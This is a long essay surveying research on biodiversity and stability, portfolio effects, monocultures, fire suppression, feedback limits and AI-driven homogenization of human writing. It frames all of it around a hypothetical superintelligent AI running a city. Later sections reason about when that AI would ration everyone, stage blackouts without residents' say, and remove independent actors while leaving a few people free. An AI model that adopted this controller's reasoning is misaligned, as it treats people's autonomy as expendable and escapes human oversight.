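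Interaction strength may also fall as the number of species rises. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) cites a finding that more diverse microbial communities have weaker interactions. At a connectance of 0.1, a community of 200 species is stable if their interaction strength is below 0.22. May meant his result as a provocation and urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real ecosystems stable.

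### Steadier totals, less steady parts

May's criterion requires every species to return to its usual numbers, but a farmer who cuts hay cares mainly about the total. If the clover fails one summer and grass grows in its place, the hay harvest stays stable even though the clover population doesn't. Ecologists reconciled much of Elton's view with May's by distinguishing the stability of the total from the stability of each species.

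Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, measured both. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, they sowed 168 plots, each nine metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 kinds of perennial plant, chosen at random from 18. They weeded the plots several times a year to keep other species out. Every August from 1996 to 2005, they clipped strips of each plot and weighed the dried plants. The disturbances came from the weather. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold.

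The study defined stability as a plot's average yield divided by the standard deviation of its yield from year to year. By this measure, the most diverse plots were about 70% more stable than plots with a single species. Individual species, however, were less stable in plots with more species.

Tilman and colleagues found two causes of the greater stability of diverse plots. One was averaging, because some species did well in years when others did badly or less well. The other was greater growth. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had on average 180% more plant matter than plots with one, so a swing of the same size was a smaller share of the total. They found no evidence of a third possible cause, that competing species increasingly made up for each other's losses as diversity rose.

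Because stability is measured as the average yield divided by its typical variation, a diverse plot can be more stable and still vary by more tonnes. Suppose a single-species field yields 100 tonnes in an average year and typically varies by 25, a stability of 4. A mixed field with 180% more growth and 70% more stability would yield 280 tonnes and typically vary by 41. But an AI that needed only 100 tonnes could sow the mixture on about a third of the land. If the variation shrank in proportion, the yield would typically vary by only 15 tonnes.

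This AI would have reason to keep the plants mixed, but an AI that wanted a fixed amount of each plant would have reason to grow them separately. In Ashby's terms, the plants in May's model are disturbances to one another, but at Cedar Creek they also supply responses to the weather. Removing plants, like removing hauliers, therefore takes away some disturbances and some responses. Stability also depended on which species were present as well as how many, since plots that included legumes were less stable.

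### The arithmetic of averaging

Ecologists call the benefit of averaging the portfolio effect, after the advice to investors to spread their money over many shares. Suppose a total has *n* equal parts. Each has variance *v*, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the parts vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall together. The variance of their average is

$$v\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

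With ten parts and a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is *v* × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28*v*, or 28% of a single part's variance. The average's typical swing is therefore about half as large as a single part's.

| Correlation between parts | Variance with 2 parts | With 10 parts | With 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
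| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The variance never falls below the correlation, however many parts there are. In the earlier example of 10,000 households, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the typical swing in total demand from 100 kilowatts to about 4,500.

Daniel Schindler and colleagues analysed five decades of records of sockeye salmon returning to spawn in the Bristol Bay region of Alaska. According to Scientific American, each salmon returns to the place where it hatched, so every lake and stream keeps its own population. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports detectable genetic differences between populations in streams less than a mile apart. A year that is bad for one population may be good for another.

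Schindler and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the total number of salmon returning each year varied less than half as much as it would if they all belonged to one uniform population. They also calculated that a single population would force the fishery to close ten times as often. The portfolio formula gives about the same reduction in variation for several hundred equal populations with a correlation of 0.2 between them.

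Populations can lose this protection without any of them disappearing. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, compared Bristol Bay with the Snake River basin in the north-western United States, which people have altered much more. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin became more synchronized, while those in Bristol Bay showed no such trend. Hatcheries were raising more of the Snake River's fish over the same period, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they were the cause. Carlson and Satterthwaite (2010), in *Weakened portfolio effects in California’s recently collapsed Central Valley fall-run Chinook salmon*, report a similar loss of protection further south. For ten equal populations, a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the variance of the average from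 28% to 82% of a single population's, and an AI that only counted populations would not detect the change.

Diversity can also be a disadvantage in the short run. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied nine Bristol Bay populations whose fish differed in how long they spent in fresh water and at sea. Populations with more of this diversity grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. An AI that judged them on a few years of data might therefore replace the diverse populations with uniform ones and lose the faster long-term growth.

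### When the total swings too

Experiments with bacteria complicate the division between steady totals and unsteady parts. In *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* (2022), Hu, Amor and colleagues tested predictions that physicists had developed from ideas like May's. According to MIT's *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, the team built communities of 2 to 48 species. They could strengthen the interactions by supplying more food, which let the populations grow larger and make their surroundings more acidic.

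With few species and weak interactions, every species survived and population sizes stabilized. As the researchers added species or food, some species died out and the populations of the rest stabilized. When they added still more, population sizes kept fluctuating. *Disturbed or undisturbed ecosystems?* (2024), an account from CIRAD, the French research institute where one of the team works, notes that nothing outside the communities caused these fluctuations. The fluctuating communities lost fewer of their species than those that had stabilized after extinctions.

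In these communities, averaging didn't keep the total steady. *Theoretical alternatives to the Lotka-Volterra model*, a supplement to the experiment, reports that changes in the total density of bacteria closely tracked changes in the mix of species. The result probably differs from Cedar Creek's because the prairie plants were responding to the weather, whereas the bacteria were disturbing one another, so adding more of them added disturbances. A city faces both kinds of disturbance. A mixture of crops may help it through a drought, but a mixture of traders who all react to each other's prices may produce its own booms and shortages.

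A later study gives mixed support to Elton's view that diverse communities are better at keeping out invaders. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, started 17 communities with 20 species each and later introduced new species. The eight communities that fluctuated had kept about twice as many species as the stable ones. Invaders succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts on these more diverse communities but in only 1 of 60 on the stable ones. But when food was scarce and interactions were weak, starting with 20 species instead of 12 lowered the success rate of invaders from 85% to 56%. In these experiments, the number of species alone did not predict whether greater diversity would help or hinder invaders.

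Recent work covering many kinds of organism gives Elton some support. Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship*, found that greater diversity was associated with greater stability in long-term records, although the reasons differed between groups of species. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, conclude from earlier studies that no single relationship holds everywhere, partly because "stability" can mean resisting a shock, recovering from it, or staying steady over a long period. In earlier experiments, microbial communities with more species stayed steadier over time but resisted warming less well, and plant communities with more species resisted drought less well.

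Kunze and colleagues also ran an experiment with five species of diatom, a single-celled alga, from the North Sea. They grew the species alone and in mixtures while the temperature rose steadily, fluctuated each day, or did both. They then compared each mixture's stability with what they expected from how its species behaved alone. Overall, mixtures were more stable than expected, and mixtures of two species benefited most. The benefit was smaller with four or five species, and under steady warming these larger mixtures were less stable than expected. The researchers suggest that larger mixtures are more likely to include fast-growing species, which may lose more growth under stress.

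Stress also mattered in *Revisiting the classical biodiversity–ecosystem functioning and stability relationships in microbial microcosms*, in which researchers grew bacterial communities of 1 to 16 species. Diversity steadied the communities' growth in ordinary conditions but not when the researchers starved them or added salt, and under starvation the more diverse communities died faster. Together, these studies give a controller a fairly good reason to keep diversity if it wants steady totals over years of ordinary fluctuations, but a weaker reason if it mainly fears a single severe shock.

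### Crops that share a weakness

Farmers have long reduced variety on purpose, usually by growing one crop over a large area, which is called a monoculture. The word also covers any system whose parts are nearly identical and so share the same weaknesses. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop.

The corn had become vulnerable because seed companies wanted to save labour. To produce hybrid seed, they had to stop one parent line from pollinating itself, so they paid crews to pull off its tassels by hand. A line from Texas had sterile tassels, which removed the need for this work, and by 1970 most American corn carried the trait. The same trait made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus. Farmers were growing many different hybrids that year, but most shared this susceptibility, so a count of named varieties would have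 made the crop seem more diverse than it was.

Rice growers in Yunnan, China, later tried adding variety. Their glutinous rice sold well but was vulnerable to a fungal disease called blast, while their hybrid rice mostly resisted it. Youyong Zhu and colleagues reported in 2000 on a trial in which thousands of farmers planted rows of glutinous rice among the hybrid. Compared with glutinous rice grown alone, the glutinous rice in these mixed fields had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more for the same number of plants. In the mixed fields, a spore from a diseased plant was more likely to land on a neighbour it couldn't infect.

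Reduced disease was probably only part of the reason for the higher yield. According to ECHOcommunity, a site for people working in agricultural development, the taller glutinous plants may also have caught more light when they stood among shorter ones. By the end of the two-year trial, the farmers had stopped using fungicide. But some other combinations of rice the researchers tried didn't control blast, so the farmers had to mix the right varieties.

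These cases show that uniform crops can fail badly, but they don't show that farmers were wrong to plant them. After the blight, seed companies went back to pulling off tassels, and yields recovered the next year. American farmers still grow corn in vast uniform fields because these yield well and suit machinery. The Yunnan farmers could separate their two kinds of rice because they harvested by hand. A superintelligent AI with capable robots might sort mixed grain easily, which would give it less reason than people have to grow monocultures.

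### How far the comparison holds

The grassland results may not carry over to farms, where breeders have spent decades improving single crops. In an earlier Cedar Creek paper, *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment*, Tilman, Reich and colleagues found that many of the diverse plots outgrew even the best single-species plot. Diversity there brought both more growth and more stability, so a controller would not have had to choose between them, as it often would with crops.

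Suppose a uniform crop yields 100 units in nine years out of ten and 85 in the tenth, when disease strikes, while a mixture yields 95 every year. The uniform crop averages 98.5, so an AI that wanted the most food would plant it. An AI that could never let supply fall below 90 would need the mixture, unless it could store 5 units from the good years to cover the bad one. A disease that destroyed the whole harvest would require a much larger store, and an AI that had never seen such a disease might not know to build one.

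Ecosystems also have no controller, so the ecological evidence concerns what happens when nobody intervenes. Nobody watched the Cedar Creek plots and watered the ones that were drying out. An AI running the city's farms could do that, and might keep a uniform field more stable than an unattended mixture. The experience of managers who have suppressed fires and floods is better evidence about whether intervention works for long.

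An AI that wanted the protection of diversity could also choose which diversity to have, instead of keeping whatever it found. Diversity protects a total, such as a city's food supply, only when its parts fail for different reasons. A thousand kinds of wheat that all die in the same frost are no safer than one. After testing how each crop responds to frost, drought and disease, the AI might find that six kinds protected the city's food supply nearly as well as sixty.

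The same would go for people. To protect the bread supply, the AI might keep several independent groups of bakers with different ovens and suppliers, but differences in their religion or taste in music wouldn't help.

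## What happens when managers suppress variation

Foresters and fisheries managers try to hold their systems steady, as the city's AI would, whereas nobody steered the Cedar Creek meadows. In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that such managers often succeed at first but fail later, because narrowing a system's natural range of variation reduces its resilience, or capacity to absorb shocks. They used "command and control" to mean top-down management that responds to each surprise with more control.

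They thought early success made things worse. An agency that has brought a river or forest under control may cut its research and monitoring and concentrate on controlling it more efficiently. Meanwhile, people invest expecting the control to last, and demand more control when trouble starts.

*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox 2016) combines this account with two others, including James Scott's work on how governments simplify what they govern. In one of Scott's examples, German foresters planted a single species of conifer and lost many of the forest's birds and spiders. They put up nesting boxes, raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to tend and brought spiders back, with mixed results. The old forest had kept all these animals without help. Similarly, if the AI closed the city's cafés, it might have to replace the owner who noticed when an elderly customer stopped coming in.

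Cox also gives the counter-argument that a manager with a single goal may preserve whatever that goal depends on, as when protecting one endangered species also protects its habitat. If the AI knows that its orchards need bees, it will keep bees. The thesis is therefore most worrying when a manager doesn't know what its goal depends on.

### A century of putting out fires

In the dry conifer forests of western North America, frequent mild fires used to clear dead wood and saplings but leave large trees alive. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these fires from scars on 1,240 trees in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. It identifies 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899, with a median gap of three years and a longest gap of 12. The next significant fire came 78 years later, in 1977.

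The United States spent decades trying to put out every wildfire. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*, fires in August 1910 burned millions of acres and killed more than 90 people, and Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget the next year. From 1935, the Forest Service told crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was first reported. The area burned each year fell from a peak of 50 million acres in 1930 to about 3 million in 1966.

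Meanwhile, young trees and dead wood accumulated. Since 1995, severe fires, which kill most or all of the trees, have burned a quarter of the 240,000 hectares that Wion and colleagues studied. Earlier severely burned patches generally covered less than 300 hectares. Within the area of one 2011 fire, severe fires have removed 71% of the forest. Much of it may not grow back within a human lifetime, because most of the conifers' seeds land within 100 metres of the parent tree.

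Suppression wasn't the only cause. After the railway reached New Mexico in 1879, millions of sheep and cattle ate the grass that had carried mild fires, and settlers disrupted Indigenous burning. The last of these mild fires burned in 1899, more than a decade before the 1910 disaster, so the national policy prolonged the gap but can't have started it. A severe drought has also made recent fires worse. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* reports that severe fire increased in the southern Rockies but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest.

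Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of suppression in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* by simulating fires with the same weather, fuel and starting points and varying only the firefighters' response. Crews can put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that escape are unusually severe. Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. Suppression raised average severity by the same amount as 102 years of climate change would have. The simulations did not include the fuel that accumulates when crews put out a fire, so the full effect could be larger.

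But suppression still reduced the total area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that strong suppression reduced it by up to about 89% in a simulated Mediterranean landscape. So the policy replaces many mild fires with fewer, more severe ones. The result is worse where severe fires turn forest into scrub, as in the Jemez Mountains, but may be better where the forest recovers.

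### Successes that few people write about

Vaccination and building codes also reduce variation, and both have saved many lives. Holling and Meffe themselves count good hygiene and germ-killing drugs as command and control, and Cox quotes them as accepting that society's control of nature is "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit". Smallpox was a source of surprise, and hardly anyone regrets its eradication, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980.

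Successful standardization rarely becomes a case study, because people mostly investigate failures. The famous cases are therefore useful for learning how suppressing variation can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. Suppose a hundred agencies standardize something and five of them cause a disaster. The failure rate is 5%, but someone who read only about the disasters would think that standardizing always fails.

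They also don't show that a single controller does worse than many. Cox points out that private companies simplify what they manage too, and that local communities can also treat symptoms while avoiding the underlying problem.

Holling and Meffe limit their claim to systems that are complex and poorly understood. A vaccine works against a particular disease without changing the rest of a person's life, and requiring the same electrical plug in every home would be similarly narrow. A standard diet or working day would be more like fire suppression, because it would affect families, trades and friendships in ways nobody fully understands.

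### Steadier years and longer swings

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) uses models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range to study what happens when managers smooth out year-to-year changes. Each system has a threshold beyond which it shifts to a worse state and may not easily return.

The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter each year, and turns permanently murky above 1.84 grams. A simulated sewage plant adjusted its discharge to offset recent shocks. This reduced variation over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer ones, and the lake turned murky at a lower average phosphorus input than it would have without these adjustments.

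Longer swings are more dangerous because their effects accumulate. Suppose a lake loses as much phosphorus each year as enters in an average year. If inputs alternate between 10 units above average one year and 10 below the next, the lake's phosphorus never rises more than 10 units above its starting level. If five high years come before five low ones, it rises by 50.

The other models gave similar results. When the fishery manager smoothed the catch, the fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate, partly because smoothing also slightly raised the average catch. When the range manager kept the amount of grass steadier from year to year, it took fewer cattle for woody plants to replace the grass. Allowing more short-term variation kept the grass abundant at every number of cattle tested.

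Smoothing can also hide a warning, because an ecosystem's fluctuations usually grow as it approaches a threshold, and a manager who damps them may not notice the growth. Carpenter and colleagues caution that they studied only a few models. The sewage plant also moved variation from short periods to long ones, whereas removing the phosphorus altogether would have protected the lake.

### Bode's integral

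Bode's integral is an exact version of this trade-off for a standard class of feedback systems. Suppose the AI can't foresee the demand for bread, so it changes each day's delivery by half of the previous day's unexpected demand. If demand stays 100 tonnes above the plan for weeks, the AI sends 50 extra tonnes a day and halves the shortage. But if demand alternates daily between 100 tonnes above the plan and 100 below it, the AI always adjusts in the wrong direction, and its error grows to 150 tonnes. Reversing the rule would reduce this error, but it would worsen the shortage when demand stayed above the plan.

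| How demand varies, by up to 100 tonnes | Largest error if the AI follows yesterday's demand | Largest error if it bets against yesterday's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high for weeks | 50 | 150 |
| Rises and falls over six days | 87 | 132 |
| Rises and falls over three days | 132 | 87 |
| Reverses every day | 150 | 50 |

The six-day and three-day figures are the heights of smooth waves. If S(ω) is the factor by which the AI multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, then both rules satisfy

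$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The frequency runs from 0, for a disturbance that never changes, to π, for one that reverses every day. A factor below 1 has a negative logarithm, so if the AI damps disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others.

This holds under four conditions:

- The system is linear, so doubling a disturbance doubles its effect.
- The system's rules don't change over time.
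- The controller responds to each disturbance at least one step late.
- The system is stable under control, and nothing in the loop would run away if left alone.

If the system would be unstable without feedback, the integral is greater than zero and the trade-off is worse. For systems that change continuously instead of in daily steps, the theorem also requires the loop's response to fall off quickly enough at high frequencies. Carpenter and colleagues note that the lake isn't linear, so the theorem is only an analogy there.

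The trade-off can be mild. If the AI halves disturbances across a fifth of the frequency range and spreads the resulting amplification evenly over the rest, disturbances there grow by only 19%. This would do little harm if few disturbances occurred at those frequencies.

The AI could escape the trade-off in two ways. If it could forecast tomorrow's demand, it could deliver the right amount, because Bode's integral covers only controllers that react after demand changes. Or it could ration bread so that demand never changed. The theorem therefore shows a limit of feedback, and it may give a controller that can't forecast well a reason to restrict people.

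### Ready for the wrong shock

Good forecasts of familiar shocks can still leave a system vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a simple model of a forest on a square grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. A designer who knows where sparks are likely to land can leave gaps as firebreaks. With those firebreaks, more than 90% of the grid still had trees after a fire in their simulations.

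The best design puts most of its firebreaks where sparks are common. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives a formula for this kind of forest, by which an area where sparks are eight times rarer should have patches of trees four times as large. If sparks start landing there more often, they burn those large patches. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Small changes like this make little difference to a forest planted at random, but fires in a random forest are much larger on average.

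Newman and colleagues found that a designer could reduce the danger with little loss of yield by giving more weight to large losses. On a larger grid, the design with the highest average yield kept 90.4% of the forest. More cautious designs kept 90.0% or 88.8% but ruled out the loss of the whole forest. However, the designer still had to know where sparks would land. Newman and colleagues only conjectured that the cautious designs would also cope better with changes in the pattern of sparks.

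Carlson and Doyle give computer networks as a real example, because they cope well with the loss of a cable but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1% of the total. But hospitals, banks and airlines around the world had installed the same program, so many had to stop work at the same time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

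CrowdStrike later explained that the update relied on 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20, and that its tests had missed the mismatch. It now releases such updates in stages, so that a fault should appear on a few computers before it can reach the rest. Customers keep the advantages of identical software, including quick protection against new attacks. The city's AI could similarly introduce a new ration one district at a time. But staging wouldn't catch a fault that stayed hidden until the same event triggered it everywhere, which many people feared would happen when computers' calendars reached the year 2000.

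### Could a better controller keep enough variety?

A superintelligent AI would presumably know all this. It could store seeds and grain, divide the city into districts that can each feed themselves, and allow small disturbances. Kreider and colleagues simulated this last approach, with crews letting mild fires burn and fighting the more intense ones. Average severity fell to what unsuppressed fires would have reached 14 to 17 years earlier. They warn that people can't always do this safely, but an AI that could predict and contain fires better might manage it more often.

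Human managers have also failed for reasons that an AI might not share. According to CalMatters' *What is the 10 am rule?* (2026), researchers began to notice suppression's drawbacks in the 1960s, but the Forest Service didn't officially abandon the 10 a.m. rule until 1978. In July 2026, its chief told Congress that every fire had "a full-suppression strategy". One veteran firefighter said that anyone who deliberately leaves a fire burning is held responsible for everything bad that follows. An AI with no rival wouldn't need to fear losing its job, but it might still repeat the mistake if its developers had trained it to care mainly about this year's results.

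Planned disturbances would also affect the residents. The AI might cut off a district's power for an evening each month to check that the district could cope with a blackout. This could make the city more resilient and give the AI the warning signs that smoothing hides, but the residents would have no more say over their lives than before.

Preparing for something new is harder. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is to retain critical types and ranges of natural variation, but a manager may not know which types are critical until a shock arrives. Suppose the AI has kept only six kinds of crop, enough for the frosts and diseases it has studied, and a new disease appears. If each kind has an independent 10% chance of surviving, there is a 47% chance that at least one does. With sixty kinds, the chance would be 99.8%. But if each kind has only a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of the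 sixty survives is 45%. The AI can't know each kind's chance in advance, so it can't calculate how large a reserve it needs.

Some reserves help against many kinds of shock. A year's supply of grain is useful whether frost, disease or something unheard of has destroyed the harvest, and it gives the AI a year to find a new crop. Keeping districts separate can also stop a disease from spreading, even if nobody understands the disease yet.

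However, separate districts wouldn't protect the city from a mistake by the AI that runs them all. CrowdStrike's customers were separate organizations in many countries, but the same update crashed their computers. To protect against its own mistakes, the AI would need people or machines that made their own decisions and could keep delivering food if it failed. It could build several AIs with different designs, but they might repeat its errors if it controlled their decisions. Without that control, they would be independent actors, which it might otherwise want to remove.

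An AI that allowed for its own mistakes would therefore have some reason to leave a few people free. But it might decide that one self-governing valley with its own seeds and mills was enough, and put everyone else on rations.

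## Whether AI in use already narrows human variety

Foresters and fisheries managers reduced variation on purpose. AI systems already in wide use may also be making what people write and choose more alike, without being given that task. Even if they are, that would not directly show that a controller would have reason to reduce variety. That depends on whether the increased similarity helps any system do its own job better.

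Most studies measure something closer to entropy than to variety. A writer with a chatbot can still write any story she could have written before, but she and other writers may now concentrate on fewer of those stories.

### Writing with a model's help

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative. But these stories were also more like one another.

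Doshi and Hauser analysed a fairly small set of 293 stories, but their result held up when Liu and Shu (2026) measured the stories again with three other language models in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. With all three, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 in the original.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines the results of many such experiments. People working with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people working alone, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies, though the fall is still at least 0.65 when any one of them is left out.

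*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, a large experiment from 2024, had the opposite result. People who saw many AI ideas came up with a more diverse set of their own. About 65% of the time, a random pair of their ideas differed more from each other than a random pair from the control group did. The effect of AI on diversity may therefore depend on the task and on how people come across the AI's ideas.

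AI can also change what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Extensive use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But the researchers randomized only who could use the model. Participants chose how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 wrote most or all of their essays themselves. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them.

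Their second test avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three companies' models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point.

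### How alike the models are

Advice from AI models might not make people more alike if everyone used a different model and the models gave different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers differ, using 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean unrelated.

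In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random answers to different requests. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same question will resemble each other. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so the sameness seems real but smaller than it first appeared.

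About 80% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. To check, the researchers tried to collect metaphors from people, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added about two to eight times as much diversity to the collection as each GPT-4 essay did.

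The wording of a prompt also affects how often models repeat the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

### What has changed outside experiments

Records of what people write are harder to interpret, because many things besides AI use change over time. Liu reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu later re-examined 6 million comments and found that the similarity measure mostly tracked comment length. Extending the same comments from 10 words to 150 raised their similarity by eight times the reported change. The conservatives' comments had been getting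 shorter until 2022, and when they stopped getting shorter, the change looked like a sudden shift towards sameness. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no such shift in either group.

The same error appeared on Stack Exchange, where answers on two technical question-and-answer sites had grown longer. Liu and Shu checked 12 other studies of change over time and found none that adjusted its similarity measure for length. Controlled experiments are therefore better evidence of narrowing than most studies of online platforms.

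Style may be changing more than content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made style more uniform but left the core content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts written since language models became common contain weaker clues to their authors' native languages. Losing those clues may matter a great deal to readers and writers, but it wouldn't make a city easier to supply.

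In science, AI may narrow what people study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But together they covered a narrower range of subjects, because they moved towards areas with plenty of data. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel. Both findings could be true, since a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still be about an increasingly popular subject. Neither shows that AI was the cause, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it.

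### When models learn from their users

Small effects could grow if models learn from people who have learned from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could entrench false beliefs. Suppose a resident has a hunch that the tap water is unsafe and tells the city's AI. The AI learns from her and repeats the claim to everyone, including her. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her greater confidence, so both keep counting the same evidence as new.

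In their mathematical model, one AI talks to N − 1 people. It gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group almost certainly settles on a false belief if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which old evidence is multiplied each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so old evidence soon overwhelms anything new. With weights of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the group settles on the truth. People come to agree in both cases, so a loss of variety in beliefs doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. The AI in this model only combines what people tell it, so it has no goal that agreement would serve.

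Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarized their views. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up bunched near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same small language model played everyone, including the authority, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

They also studied about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT's models, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Over time, these ideas became less diverse among people using GPT-4 but more diverse among people using GPT-3.5. After each of three model updates, diversity started to fall faster or rise more slowly. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically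 significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started bringing different tasks to the chatbot, and what they typed may not show what they believed.

### What recommenders do to choice

Companies and researchers have tested recommenders in field experiments, and the results conflict partly because "diversity" can refer to one person's choices or to everyone's. Suppose four people each listen to a single genre, and no two share one. If a recommender leads all four to split their time equally between jazz and folk, the entropy of each person's listening rises from 0 bits to 1, while the entropy of the group's listening falls from 2 bits to 1. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), which reports an experiment on Spotify, uses a similar example and notes that many studies have found individuals choosing more widely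 while the group chooses more narrowly.

Other experiments found that recommendations can increase variety. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one with about 900,000 Spotify users, in which personal recommendations made the podcasts that users streamed more diverse overall. Personal recommendations at the furniture shop Wayfair also made sales more diverse, but the comparison group saw recommendations based on popularity. These would push everyone towards the same products, so almost any personal list would look diverse beside them. In another experiment, recommending what similar customers liked led people to view a wider range of products, but had no significant effect on the range they bought.

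The evidence on news and politics is no clearer. Qiu and colleagues cite randomized trials in which recommenders reinforced people's existing views. They also cite studies with opposing findings, including one of what YouTube recommends to real users. Reviews of this research haven't reached a definite conclusion.

Field experiments usually record what people watch or buy, which may not be what they want. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes a 2019 experiment that comes closer to measuring whether people's wants change. Personalizing part of a website also narrowed what individuals chose in the parts that weren't personalized, so their habits or tastes may have changed.

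### Who gains from the sameness

Language models seem to become alike mainly because their data and training are similar. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks that call for a random answer, and used models from one family, before their final training, to predict which answer models from another family would settle on after theirs. This suggests that the sameness comes from the data and the task.

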